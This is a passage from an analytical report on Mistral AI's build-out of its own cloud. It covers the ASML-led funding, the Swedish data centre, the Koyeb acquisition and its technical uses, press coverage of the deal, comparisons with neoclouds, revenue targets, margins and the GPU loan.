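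### The ASML investment

Before the launch, Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion in three rounds: €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December and €600 million in June 2024, according to its law firm, Orrick (2025). It had presumably spent much of this on developing models. ActuIA, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2025 that Mistral was preparing to raise another $1 billion to pay for the expansion into computing.

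Mistral raised about twice that amount in a €1.7 billion round announced in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines chip factories use to print circuits. The other investors were DST Global, Andreessen Horowitz, Bpifrance, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Lightspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia was now both a shareholder in Mistral and the supplier of its most expensive equipment, so some of its investment could come back as payment for GPUs.

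The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion including the new cash, or €10 billion without it. ASML invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%, which made it the main shareholder, according to Reuters. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML (2025) describes this as an advisory role, so it gave ASML influence but not control.

The valuation was about $13.8 billion, the figure Asplund uses. Some texts print the €11.7 billion valuation as $11.7 billion, which understates it by about $2 billion. BeBeez makes the same mistake in a headline about the Swedish project described below, printing "$1.2bn" where the article has €1.2 billion, or $1.42 billion.

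Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) gives scientific research as the purpose of the round. ASML's statement is about using AI models in its products, research and operations. Neither company presented the round as money for a cloud, but the distinction between funding research and funding a cloud may not matter much in practice. Research on large models consists in large part of running GPUs, and Mistral planned to use the same GPUs to train its models and serve its customers.

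The new round changed where Mistral's money came from. ActuIA had pointed out that American funds played a large part in the earlier €600 million round, which was awkward for a company selling European independence. ASML alone supplied 76% of the new round. The American investors remained shareholders, but Mistral's largest backer was now a European industrial company with no competing cloud business.

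### The Swedish site

On February 11, 2026, Mistral and the Swedish company EcoDataCenter announced a €1.2 billion investment in an AI data centre in Borlänge, about 200 kilometres northwest of Stockholm. It was Mistral's first infrastructure project outside France. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026), Mensch chose Sweden for its low-carbon electricity, which he said mattered to the large European companies Mistral works with. He also argued that Europe could compete with the United States only if companies and governments treated it as a single market and bought European technology.

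The division of labour resembles the one in Essonne. EcoDataCenter designs, builds and operates the data centre, and Mistral leases capacity and installs the computing equipment. EcoDataCenter (2026) expected to open the facility in 2027 with Vera Rubin GPUs, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell.

EcoDataCenter is building on 20 hectares that used to belong to a paper mill, and BeBeez gives the capacity as 250 MW in the first phase and possibly 600 MW later. Mensch said Mistral would have 23 MW, about 9% of the first phase. EcoDataCenter broke ground in September 2025, before the deal, and planned to finish the first phase in early 2027, according to Data Center Map's *EcoDataCenter Borlänge*.

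It is less clear what the €1.2 billion covers. Tech.eu calls it Mistral's investment, while the joint announcement attributes it to both companies without dividing it between them. The total is about €52 million per megawatt, roughly twice the €25 million implied by Bird & Bird's figure for Essonne. Newer GPUs cost more, which may explain part of the gap. The companies also called the investment "long-term", so the total may include years of rent, or capacity that Mistral would add later.

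If Mistral had to fund most of the two sites itself, it did not have enough money. Together they would cost about €2.2 billion, €500 million more than the whole ASML-led round, and Mistral also had researchers to pay. It would therefore have to borrow, as it did for the Essonne GPUs the following month, or earn much more from customers.

The companies said that the partnership aimed to deliver "a fully European AI stack". That description fits the building, its operator and Mistral's models, but not the GPUs, which are Nvidia's according to the same announcement. EcoDataCenter has also signed CoreWeave, an American competitor of Mistral, as a customer.

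Mistral was also involved in a much larger plan, separate from its own sites. At the 2025 launch, Nvidia described a 1.4 GW campus in the Paris region that Mistral would develop with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. The campus would have 35 times the capacity of the Essonne site as first announced. It was still only a plan in February 2026, so none of Mistral Compute ran there.

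### What was working by February 2026

Mistral's timeline shows how much of its cloud existed when it agreed to buy Koyeb. The first GB200 racks arrived in July 2025, about when Fluidstack had promised them, and Mistral's engineers began assembling the software. In December, the GB300s began to arrive, and an early test (alpha) version of the software started running on the GB200s. By February 2026, the GB200s were in production, doing work that users depended on.

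Those users must have been Mistral's own, or people using its chatbot and models, because the cloud's first outside customers came in March, after Mistral had agreed to buy Koyeb. Mistral describes the schedule as "zero to cloud in under a year". That is fast, although the February 2025 agreement with Eclairion had given it a head start with the building.

By then Eclairion provided the building and the power connection, and Nvidia provided the GPUs. Mistral had its models, its chatbot and large corporate customers that already used both. It had little of the software that would let many unrelated customers run their own applications on those GPUs without help from Mistral's engineers.

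Mistral had previously had little need for such software. When it trains a model, it is the only user of the machines. When it answers requests to its own models, it knows in advance what software will run and how much memory it needs. Its on-premises customers each had their own hardware and often had help from Mistral's engineers with installation. A managed platform, however, has to accept a program that nobody at Mistral has seen, find room for it, keep it away from other customers' data, add copies when traffic rises and charge for exactly what it used.

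Mistral has not said which parts of its software were unfinished at the time, so the dates are the main evidence. The five months between the first racks and a test version may reflect hardware trouble as much as software trouble. But of the services Mistral had promised, the fully managed platform needs the most software, far more than bare-metal servers, which need the least and which a company with a working training cluster can rent out fairly soon. Mistral's current description of the cloud also suggests that the managed platform was less developed, since it ties customers' access rights to accounts in Slurm. That arrangement suits a research team training a model much better than a company that wants to run a small web application without having to manage it.

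Koyeb had designed its platform for that kind of application. The platform already ran on bare-metal servers in other companies' buildings, and Mistral's machines were in such buildings in Essonne and soon would be in Sweden.

Scale-to-zero was even more valuable to a company with its own GPUs than to Koyeb's customers. Suppose 100 customers each need one GPU for two hours a day. If each rents a GPU full-time, Mistral has to set aside 100. If Mistral can switch off idle applications and reassign their GPUs, it only has to supply 200 GPU-hours a day, which nine GPUs could handle if demand were spread evenly around the clock. In practice it would need more, because most offices are busy at the same times and large models are slow to load. But even if it needed 40 GPUs, it would have 60 left to sell or use for training.

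Koyeb had no record of running training jobs across thousands of connected GPUs, which Mistral understood much better, and its fastest restart still worked only on CPUs. Mistral could have built its own platform from the same free components, but Koyeb's false start with Kubernetes suggests that this could have taken years, and Mistral was a few weeks from its first outside customers.

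## February 2026: The agreement to buy Koyeb and the plan for its technology

On February 17, 2026, six days after the announcement about the Swedish site, Mistral and Koyeb made public a definitive agreement for Mistral to buy Koyeb. It was Mistral's first acquisition. The agreement was binding, but Koyeb would change hands only after both sides met closing conditions, which Koyeb mentioned but did not list. Neither company disclosed the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026).

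Koyeb's staff were to join Mistral's engineering team in March, under Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and chief technology officer. Reports differ on how many people were to move. Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* gives 13 employees, including the three founders. The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* gives 13 employees plus the three founders, or 16 people. SiliconANGLE and *Mistral AI and Koyeb* (2026), a blog post that appears to reproduce Mistral's own announcement, also give 16. Sixteen is almost certainly right, and Techzine probably included the founders in the 13 by mistake.

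Those 16 people were running tens of thousands of applications for Koyeb's customers. Koyeb promised that its service would continue without disruption and that the entire team would be "fully dedicated to working on Mistral Compute". It could keep both promises only if its platform became part of Mistral Compute fairly quickly, which it said it expected "in the coming months". Until then, a very small team would have to run Koyeb's cloud while helping to build Mistral's.

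The companies named five uses for Koyeb's technology, and Koyeb had at least part of what each one needed.

### Running models on demand

Koyeb's customers could already choose an open model from a catalogue and start it on a GPU without installing anything. Koyeb added Mistral Small 3.1 to the catalogue in March 2025, according to its list of updates. Each copy of a model could use up to eight GPUs, enough for most open models.

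Mistral's hardware differed from the servers Koyeb had been renting. In a GB200 rack, one very fast network connects all 72 GPUs, so a large model can spread over many more than eight GPUs. To use such a rack fully, Koyeb's scheduler would have to find a group of free GPUs in the same rack, start them together, and reschedule the whole group's work if one failed.

The Grace processors in those racks were another complication because they use the Arm design. Most servers use x86, and programs built for x86 must be rebuilt to run on Arm, so an ordinary x86 container would fail on a GB200 rack. Mistral could ask customers for Arm versions or run their x86 applications on other machines. By September 2026 it listed both Grace and x86 processors in its cloud, so it could do either.

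### Sandboxes for AI-written code

SiliconANGLE reported that Mistral would use Koyeb's technology to improve the sandbox feature it already offered to users of its coding models. Koyeb Sandboxes had been available in preview for only three months. In that time, Koyeb had made them start faster and added automatic deletion. In the week of the deal, it also let developers control them from the command line, according to Koyeb's *Changelog #111*.

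Nine days after the announcement, Koyeb (2026) published a tutorial on running Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, in one of these sandboxes. A short program creates the sandbox, copies in a small web application and asks Vibe to add a feature. It then puts the changed application online so the developer can try it. The whole process takes less than a minute, according to Koyeb's *Changelog #112*.

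Vibe needs an access key to call Mistral's models, and the tutorial's program puts the customer's key inside the sandbox, where the isolation does not protect it from malicious code. A safer design would keep the key outside and add it to each request after the request leaves the sandbox. Mistral was in a good position to build this because, after the purchase, it would control both the sandbox and the service that checks the key.

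Koyeb's *Default Sandbox Image*, a documentation page from after the announcement, lists the software Koyeb installs in every new sandbox unless the customer chooses otherwise. The list includes Vibe alongside the coding tools Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The page still describes Sandboxes as a public preview, so turning them into a finished product was also part of the remaining work.

### Hosting MCP servers

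The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the American AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that gives a model access to a particular set of tools or data.

For example, a manufacturer might write an MCP server for its stock database. The company's chatbot first gets a list of the server's tools and passes it to the model. When an employee asks whether a part is in stock, the model picks the search tool and fills in the part number. The server runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to write an answer.

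Such a server may do only a few seconds of work a day, so keeping a machine running for it is wasteful. But under an earlier version of the protocol, the chatbot and the server had to hold a connection open, which made the server hard to switch off. Koyeb (2025) showed developers how to use a newer version, Streamable HTTP, which can work with ordinary web requests. The server can answer one request, store nothing about it and go to sleep.

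Running MCP servers was probably the easiest of the five uses for Koyeb. These servers rarely need a GPU, so they can use Light Sleep, whose restart delay is short compared with the seconds a model may take to answer. However, a chatbot that used only HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol, could not wake its server.

Permissions are a harder problem. A server connected to a payroll system has to identify which employee is asking and check whether that employee may see the answer. Koyeb could host the server, but somebody still had to connect it to each company's accounts and access rules. Many of the most useful databases are also on private networks that an outside cloud cannot reach without special arrangements.

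### Installing models on customers' own machines

Mistral AI said in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, published in August 2026, that most of its customers ran its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Of the five uses, this one therefore concerned the largest group of existing customers.

Koyeb already offered such installations to large customers, and its platform could run on servers from many suppliers. But the control plane for Koyeb's public service ran on Google's cloud, and a bank that keeps its models in-house to avoid depending on outside companies would be unlikely to accept a similar arrangement.

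An on-premises version therefore needs its own control plane, small enough to run on a few servers and able to work without an internet connection. The customer's staff must also be able to install and update it. Koyeb has not said how far its existing installations met these requirements. Even a partly automated process could save Mistral's engineers much of the time they spent on installation.

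Scale-to-zero is worth less on a customer's premises than in a public cloud, where the provider can rent the idle GPU to someone else. A company that owns eight GPUs saves some electricity, but it doesn't gain much more unless it has other work for them.

### Getting more work from each GPU

Mistral also wanted to use its own GPUs more efficiently. Suppose a provider runs four models, each small enough to fit on one GPU, and adds copies on more GPUs as traffic grows. The table shows how many GPUs each model needs at different times of day. The numbers are hypothetical and don't come from Koyeb or Mistral.

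| Model | 8:00 to 16:00 | 16:00 to 24:00 | 0:00 to 8:00 | GPUs if each model has its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Coding agent | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Document processing | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Specialist translation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 10 | 24 |

With dedicated GPUs, the provider has to buy enough for each model's busiest period, 24 in all. They are busy for 280 of a possible 576 GPU-hours a day, or 49%. If the models share a pool, the provider needs only 16, enough for the busiest period overall. With two spares for surprises, it would have 18 GPUs, busy 65% of the time. The six GPUs it no longer needs would rent for $360 a day at the $2.50 an hour that Koyeb charged for an H100 at the end of 2025.

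The whole saving comes from the document processing, because it is the only job that peaks at night. If it peaked during office hours too, the pool would need 24 GPUs, the same as before. This matters for a cloud with European customers, because their offices open and close within a few hours of one another. Mistral would need other work for the GPUs at night, and its own training runs are an obvious candidate.

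GPUs in a shared pool also have to switch between models, which means loading a different set of weights each time. A model with 35 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 70 GB. Loading it takes 70 seconds from storage elsewhere in the data centre at an assumed 1 GB a second, 14 seconds from a disk in the same server at 5 GB a second, and 1.4 seconds from the server's main memory at 50 GB a second. Creating the virtual machine and starting the software that runs the model would add to each time.

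Loading uses very little of the pool's capacity. Even 100 changes a day from disk would take about 23 minutes of GPU time, out of the 432 hours that 18 GPUs provide. The main problem is the wait for users. Overnight document processing can start 14 seconds late without anyone noticing, but a translator who waits 14 seconds for one sentence may give up on the service.

The provider can shorten the wait by starting extra copies of the office assistant shortly before eight, or by keeping one GPU on translation all day even when it is idle. It can also hold all four models in main memory, which would take 280 GB, a manageable amount for a large GPU server. Each of these measures gives up some of the saving.

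Koyeb already had scale-to-zero and autoscaling for GPUs, but not Light Sleep. Its autoscaler responded only after traffic changed, so loading models before the morning rush would require a forecast. Mistral would also need a way to switch GPUs to training at night and back to serving models in the morning. Slurm and Nomad track free machines separately, so unless they were linked, both could assign work to the same server.

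### What changed for Koyeb's customers

Koyeb immediately limited new customers to the Pro plan or a more expensive one, and it planned to remove the Starter plan soon. Starter had no monthly fee, charged for usage and included a free allowance, according to Koyeb's *Pro and Scale Plans*. Pro costs $29 a month and includes $10 of computing, while the next plan, Scale, costs $299 and includes $100. A new customer with a hobby project, who could previously have joined for free, now had to pay at least $348 a year.

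Existing customers kept their plans and did not need a Mistral account. Koyeb continued to bill and support them itself. It said their data would "not immediately" go to Mistral and promised to tell them if that changed.

The end of free sign-ups reversed a promise Koyeb had made in October 2023. A year after the American cloud company Heroku ended its free service, Koyeb answered the worry that it would do the same: "yes our free tier will remain free". Koyeb's post *Sustaining free compute in a hostile environment* explains that the company wanted hobbyists who liked the platform to recommend it to their employers, who would pay. But free computing also attracted fraudsters and cryptocurrency miners. In October 2022, miners started hundreds of deployments at once and mined while Koyeb's servers were still building their applications. Two months later, abuse was so widespread that Koyeb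 asked every new user for a payment card, a rule it had relaxed by the time it wrote the post.

Koyeb expected bare-metal servers and scale-to-zero to keep the free tier affordable. Scale-to-zero arrived most of a year late, and it saves no money on miners, whose applications are never idle. Koyeb closed the free tier to newcomers in 2026, saying it was "operationally intensive" to sustain. That explanation is easy to believe, since a team of 16 was about to take on a second cloud. Mistral also sold mainly to large companies through its own staff, so it had less need of recommendations from hobbyists.

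The Starter plan may never have disappeared. In August 2026 Koyeb's *Pricing Frequently Asked Questions* still offered every organisation a free web service and told new Pro customers that they could move down to Starter at any time. But the page was probably out of date, because it also referred readers to Koyeb's public roadmap for progress on scale-to-zero, a feature that had been available since December 2024.

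### Koyeb up to December 2026

Neither company seems to have announced that the purchase closed, but Koyeb's people apparently did move to Mistral. The programme for a Paris event on April 16, *Building AI Cloud Infrastructure in France & Europe* (2026), introduces Yann Léger, a Koyeb founder, as the person "who will be leading Mistral AI's cloud computing division after its acquisition" of Koyeb. Putting him in charge of the whole division would be strange if the deal were in doubt, so it probably closed in the spring. Koyeb's documentation still had a banner in August saying that Koyeb "is joining" Mistral, but the banner, like the pricing page, may have been out of date.

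Koyeb kept improving its platform at first. In its first list of updates after the announcement, Koyeb said that new applications and sandboxes became reachable 30% to 50% faster. It also said it had fixed a scale-to-zero bug that had sometimes put applications to sleep as soon as they started.

The platform was still running under its own name in December. On December 4, Koyeb reported a problem on its status page with a service from Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects web traffic, according to *Koyeb* (2026) on outages.live, a site that collects such notices. Koyeb had reported 36 incidents in 90 days, half of them lasting nine minutes or less and the longest almost five hours. At least the six most recent concerned Cloudflare, so the total is not a good measure of how reliable Koyeb's own machines were. Ten months after agreeing to join a European cloud, Koyeb was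 still monitoring an American supplier and warning customers about its problems.

The public record does not show any Mistral product running on Koyeb's technology. In September, Mistral's cloud page did not mention Koyeb at all, even in its month-by-month history of Mistral Compute, which included the Swedish site. The February tutorial shows that a customer can run Vibe on Koyeb, but not that Mistral uses Koyeb for its own service.

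The closest match is Vibe Code Web, which lets developers hand coding tasks to agents through a web browser. Mistral AI's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* says the agents work in "a managed cloud sandbox" and return their changes for the developer to review. Koyeb Sandboxes do something very similar, and this is the use that SiliconANGLE reported in February. Mistral does not appear to have said whether it built Vibe Code Web with Koyeb's software, but cloud companies seldom tell customers which internal programs they use. It may well have done so, or it could equally have kept its earlier sandboxes and put Koyeb's engineers to work on something else.

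## February 2026: How the press described the deal, and how far the facts bore it out

Journalists covering the deal in February had two company statements but no price, and outsiders could not yet use Mistral's cloud. They mostly described the purchase in one of three ways: Mistral was turning from a model developer into a full-stack provider, Europe was getting an alternative to the American clouds, or Mistral was growing fast enough to justify its valuation.

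### Who said what

The "full-stack" description came from Mistral itself. Landauro (2026) reported for Reuters, in *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb*, that Mistral saw the purchase as a step towards "a full-stack AI champion". TechCrunch's *Mistral AI buys Koyeb in first acquisition to back its cloud ambitions* uses almost the same phrase, "full-stack player", and cites the launch of Mistral Compute and a Mistral press release as support.

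Some analysts went further and compared Mistral to an "AI hyperscaler" with a narrower focus, according to longform.social's *Mistral AI deepens compute ambitions with Koyeb acquisition* (2026). The article quotes Prabhu Ram of Cybermedia Research and Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research. Both work for market-research firms and, unlike several other commentators, had no obvious stake in the deal.

The Next Web described the purchase as part of a wider European effort to build AI without depending on US hyperscalers, and cited the Swedish data centre as further evidence. IO+'s *Mistral AI buys Koyeb to power EU AI sovereignty* (2026), which an AI program wrote under human supervision, makes the same case. Floriane de Maupeou of the investment fund Serena told TechCrunch that the combined company would help lay "the foundations of sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe". Serena had led Koyeb's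 $7 million round and was about to sell its stake, so she was unlikely to play the deal down. HumanXAI's *Mistral's First Acquisition Signals a Structural Shift in European AI* (2026) repeats her remark.

Techzine linked the purchase to Mistral's annualised revenue of $400 million and its target of $1 billion for 2026. HumanXAI added the company's $13.8 billion valuation. Neither gave evidence that Koyeb had contributed to those figures or soon would.

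SiliconANGLE and longform.social both wrote that Mistral "has acquired" Koyeb, although the companies had only signed an agreement with conditions still to meet. Reuters and TechCrunch correctly wrote that Mistral had agreed to buy it. An analyst's note of April 1, *Mistral AI acquires Koyeb for serverless platform; building compute infrastructure service* (Shih, 2026), still referred to a definitive agreement.

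### Mistral beside the neoclouds

Mistral was far smaller than companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The table compares it with CoreWeave and Amsterdam-based Nebius. Both companies published their own revenue and spending figures. Nebius's power figures come from Parameter, a financial news site, and MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, a machine-written summary.

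| | Mistral | Nebius | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power in use at the end of 2025 | Part of a 40 MW site | About 170 MW | Over 850 MW |
| Power planned or under contract in early 2026 | 63 MW | Over 2,000 MW | About 3,100 MW |
| Revenue | Over $400 million annualised in January 2026 | $530 million in 2025 | $5.1 billion in 2025 |
| Spending on property and equipment in 2025 | Not published | $4.1 billion | $10.3 billion |

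Mistral's 63 MW total consists of 40 MW in Essonne and 23 MW in Sweden. It excludes the possible expansion in Essonne and the 1.4 GW campus planned near Paris.

Some reports made Mistral look bigger than it was. Koyeb had written that Mistral "deploys" 40 MW and 18,000 GPUs "as a starting point", but ITdaily's *Mistral AI expands AI infrastructure with acquisition of Koyeb* said that the company "has" this capacity. Mistral's newer GB300 GPUs had only started to arrive in December, and the company did not borrow the money for 13,800 of them until March.

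The British neocloud Nscale shows why the difference matters. It had more than 1.3 GW of projects in its pipeline, contracts for 200,000 GB300s and a valuation of $14.6 billion, slightly more than Mistral's, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. On February 12 Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs. But in March the Guardian found that its flagship British site was still a scaffolding yard, according to The Stack's *Nscale CPO Dan Bathurst on supply chains and the future of neoclouds* (2026). Mistral had announced far less than Nscale, but at least some of its GPUs were working.

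Mistral's business also differed from Nebius's. Nebius rents large blocks of computing capacity to Meta and Microsoft, and MarketBeat reports that it had sold out in the second half of 2025 and again in early 2026. Mistral made its money from models, software and engineering help, and its cloud had no outside customers until March. It was therefore not yet a neocloud, and being "full-stack" was still a goal.

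Still, even a small site could change Mistral's business greatly. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds* estimates that GPU clouds often take in $7 million to $13 million a year per megawatt. At those rates, 40 MW would bring in $280 million to $520 million, about as much as everything else Mistral sold. The lower end looks more realistic. Nebius had annualised revenue of $1.2 billion from its AI cloud and about 170 MW in use, or about $7 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave's results for the last quarter of 2025 give a similar figure.

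Mistral could not rent out all of that capacity, because it needed some to train models. It planned to serve customers during the day and train on the same chips at night, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. But even half of the low estimate, $140 million a year, would be a substantial new business for a company with $400 million in revenue.

### What 16 people could change

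Koyeb's team could help Mistral sell more of the GPU time it already had, but could not build data centres or obtain more GPUs. Other AI clouds were buying small software companies too. CoreWeave bought Monolith, which makes AI tools for engineers, and Marimo, which makes a programming notebook. Nebius bought Tavily, whose software lets AI agents search the web, as Nebius's managers explain in Moomoo's *Nebius Q4 2025 earnings conference call*. CoreWeave spent $108 million in cash on acquisitions in 2025, about 1% of what it spent on property and equipment.

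A rough calculation shows why software can be worth buying at that scale. A fleet of 18,000 GPUs provides about 158 million GPU-hours a year. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* gives a list price of $4.40 an hour for a B200, a GPU of the same generation as Mistral's. At that price, each extra percentage point of GPU time sold would bring Mistral about $7 million a year. Large customers pay less than the list price, but even at half of it, five extra points would bring in more than $17 million a year. That would be a good return on a team of 16, if customers want the extra hours.

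How much Koyeb could add depended partly on how quickly GPU applications restart, and some of the coverage got this wrong. Koyeb's documentation says that only CPU applications can restart in under 200 milliseconds, so an idle GPU application takes longer to wake. SiliconANGLE reported the figure without mentioning this limit, and IO+ explicitly connected it with GPUs. The mistake is partly understandable, because Koyeb's marketing page *AI Inference* also advertises a "sub 200ms cold-start" without the limit.

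Ram, one of the analysts, said that Koyeb would help with on-premises installations, GPU use and the scaling of inference. All three benefits appear in Mistral's own press release, so his comment is weak independent support. Shah's reasoning was more useful. He thought Koyeb mattered because Mistral had much less to spend on infrastructure than the hyperscalers and had to get more from each machine. He also thought Mistral was unlikely to compete with them in general-purpose inference "at this point".

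In *The Mistral–Koyeb Deal and the Shift Toward Architectural Maturity in AI*, published three weeks after the announcement, Varughese (2026) interpreted the deal much more broadly, as a sign that infrastructure, rather than model quality, was holding companies back. He argued that they should run models in many places close to their users. Varughese works in marketing at Akamai, an American company that sells this kind of distributed cloud.

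His advice suits Koyeb's ten rented locations better than Mistral's plan for two large sites. But within Europe, distance matters less than he suggests. Madrid and Borlänge are 2,600 kilometres apart, and light in optical fibre makes the round trip in about 26 milliseconds. Even if real cables and equipment tripled that time, most people would hardly notice the delay in a chatbot that takes a second or more to answer. Distance matters more for uses such as live speech or controlling a machine.

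### A European alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Buying Koyeb would give Mistral software of its own and people who knew how to run it. This helped sovereignty mainly by reducing the number of outsiders needed to keep the service running. Koyeb owned no data centres, and the purchase did not reduce Mistral's reliance on Nvidia. It also added no legal protection, since both companies were already French.

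The purchase would at first add another American dependency, because Koyeb ran its control plane on Google's cloud, according to its published list of suppliers. Mistral could remove that dependency by moving Koyeb's software to its own machines. In that respect, the deal offered at least as much independence to Koyeb's customers as to Mistral's.

The Next Web wrote that Mistral was offering a homegrown alternative to the three big American clouds, but its services only partly overlapped with theirs. An online shop that runs entirely on Amazon's cloud, for example, might use it to store orders in a database, keep product photos, manage staff passwords, analyse sales, and run an AI model that answers customers' questions. Mistral could supply the model and the GPUs, and Koyeb's platform could run the website and the program that connects it to the model. The shop could leave the rest with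 Amazon and remain dependent on it, though with a smaller bill, or combine services from other European companies.

Mistral was also investing far less than its US rivals. Synergy estimated that US cloud providers were investing €10 billion a quarter in Europe. At that rate, they invested about as much every 11 days as the €1.2 billion Mistral planned to invest in Sweden. Ram listed GPU access, cost efficiency and the range of partners and tools around the service among the areas where Mistral trailed the hyperscalers.

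Mistral was also not the only European company trying to sell AI computing. Nebius planned a 240 MW data centre in Béthune, in northern France, with six times the capacity first announced for the Essonne site. But Nebius is listed on Nasdaq and has large American customers, so US authorities could probably claim jurisdiction over it more easily than over Mistral. Mistral also had its own models, which customers could run in its cloud and later move to their own machines.

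There was clearly demand for a European AI cloud. According to The Decoder, Mistral had more than 100 large corporate customers, including TotalEnergies and HSBC, and partnerships with the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia. About 60% of its revenue came from Europe. Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral offered models, software and computing that were completely independent of US companies, but The Decoder reported that some of Mistral's services still ran on American hyperscalers' servers.

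So the facts best support a narrow version of the claim, that Mistral was preparing an alternative for AI work and that Koyeb would make it easier to use. That may also have been the more sensible business. McKinsey expects the lasting neoclouds to be in markets where hyperscalers are less effective or less welcome, such as sovereign computing.

### Three versions of the revenue target

Mensch told the Financial Times on February 11 that Mistral's annualised revenue was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. That is equivalent to a little over $33 million a month.

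Reports of Mistral's revenue target for 2026 differed widely. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Mistral aimed for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, which measures the pace of sales in December. Techzine wrote of $1 billion in revenue for 2026, which would mean sales over the whole year. Gend's *Mistral AI targets €1B revenue in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relays French press reports, also refers to the whole year but gives the figure in euros.

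The table shows what each version would require if sales grew by the same percentage every month from $33 million in January.

| Target | Monthly growth needed | Sales in December | Revenue for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion annualised by December | 9% | $83 million | About $660 million |
| $1 billion earned during 2026 | 16% | $163 million | $1 billion |
| €1 billion earned during 2026 | 18% | $211 million | $1.18 billion |

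To earn €1 billion during the year, Mistral would have to end the year with annualised revenue of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the target The Decoder reported. None of the three was absurd for a company that had just grown by an average of 28% a month, though growing at that rate is much easier from $20 million than from $400 million.

Koyeb's sales were unlikely to make much difference. Neither company published them, but even $5 million a year would have added only about 1% to Mistral's annualised revenue. To help Mistral reach the target, the deal would have to make Mistral Compute easier to sell.

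### The valuation

Asplund calculated that Mistral's $13.8 billion valuation was about 34 times its annualised revenue, compared with 25 times for OpenAI, 27 for Anthropic and 29 for Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells to companies and governments. Landauro gave the valuation as $11.7 billion, but that figure was in euros, not dollars. Using it as a dollar figure lowers Mistral's ratio to 29, the same as Cohere's.

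The ratio compares a price from September 2025 with sales from January 2026. Revenue was presumably lower when ASML and the other investors agreed on the price, so they paid an even higher multiple. The Koyeb deal came five months later and therefore cannot explain the valuation. It did not test the valuation either, since Mistral announced no sale of new shares with it.

Unlike Mistral, Cohere installs its models on customers' existing infrastructure instead of building its own, as Asplund notes. Its investors still valued it at 29 times revenue. Mistral may have had good reasons to build a cloud, but it did not need one to get a high valuation.

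### What renting out GPUs does to profit

Renting out computers is usually much less profitable than selling software. McKinsey puts the gross margin on bare-metal GPU rental at 55% to 65% before depreciation, which is the cost of equipment spread over its working life. It cites reports of 14% to 16% after depreciation, labour and electricity. The hourly price of renting an H100 fell from $3 in 2023 to $2 in 2025, so a provider has only a few years to earn back what it paid for the chip. If customers use less than 80% of the available time, returns can disappear.

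The two neoclouds' accounts show how heavy the equipment costs are. Depreciation and amortisation took up 48% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 76% of Nebius's. CoreWeave almost broke even on its operations, then paid $1.2 billion in interest. Nebius had an operating loss of $596 million. Fast growth exaggerates the problem, because these companies pay for buildings and machines before customers start using them. In 2024, when CoreWeave was smaller, its operating margin was 17%.

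Software companies often have gross margins of 70% to 80%. Mistral did not publish its own, but many of its customers supplied the GPUs, so that part of its business was closer to software. If its gross margin was 75%, its existing $400 million of revenue would yield $300 million of gross profit. Another $280 million of revenue from GPU rental, at a 15% margin, would add $42 million. Revenue would rise by 70% but gross profit by only 14%, and the overall margin would fall to about 50%. An investor who still paid 34 times revenue would then be paying about 50% more for each dollar of gross profit.

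Longform.social suggested the opposite, that model developers were moving into infrastructure partly to capture higher margins. This makes sense for computing that Mistral would otherwise rent, because owning the GPUs lets it keep the supplier's margin. But if that margin is only about 15%, Mistral can't save much more than that, and interest on the loans would use up part of the saving.

Koyeb's software offered a better way to raise the margin. McKinsey argues that neoclouds need to move beyond bare metal into managed services, which keep customers longer and can earn profits closer to those of software. These services put CoreWeave and Nebius in competition with the hyperscalers that rent their GPUs. Mistral avoided that conflict in February because it had no hyperscaler customers. But it still had to show that companies would pay extra for a managed service, and it had not yet opened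 its cloud to any of them.

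## March to June 2026: Borrowed money, data centres and first customers

Mistral took on its first outside cloud customers in March 2026. On March 30 it announced its first loan, of $830 million (€722 million), to pay for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, the Essonne site where it had been installing GPUs since July 2025.

### The loan

Seven banks lent the money: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis. MUFG is Japanese, HSBC lent through its European subsidiary, and the other five are French. Bpifrance was already a shareholder in Mistral, and BNP Paribas and HSBC were already customers. These three knew the company well, but they also had more reason to want it to succeed than a lender with no such ties.

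Mistral did not publish the interest rate or the repayment period. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, says the loan consists of about $720 million and €94 million. Borrowing in dollars suits a purchase from Nvidia, but Mistral earned about 60% of its revenue in Europe, so a stronger dollar would make the dollar repayments harder to afford. The legal teams on both sides included specialists in hedging, which can protect a borrower against changes in exchange rates or interest rates.

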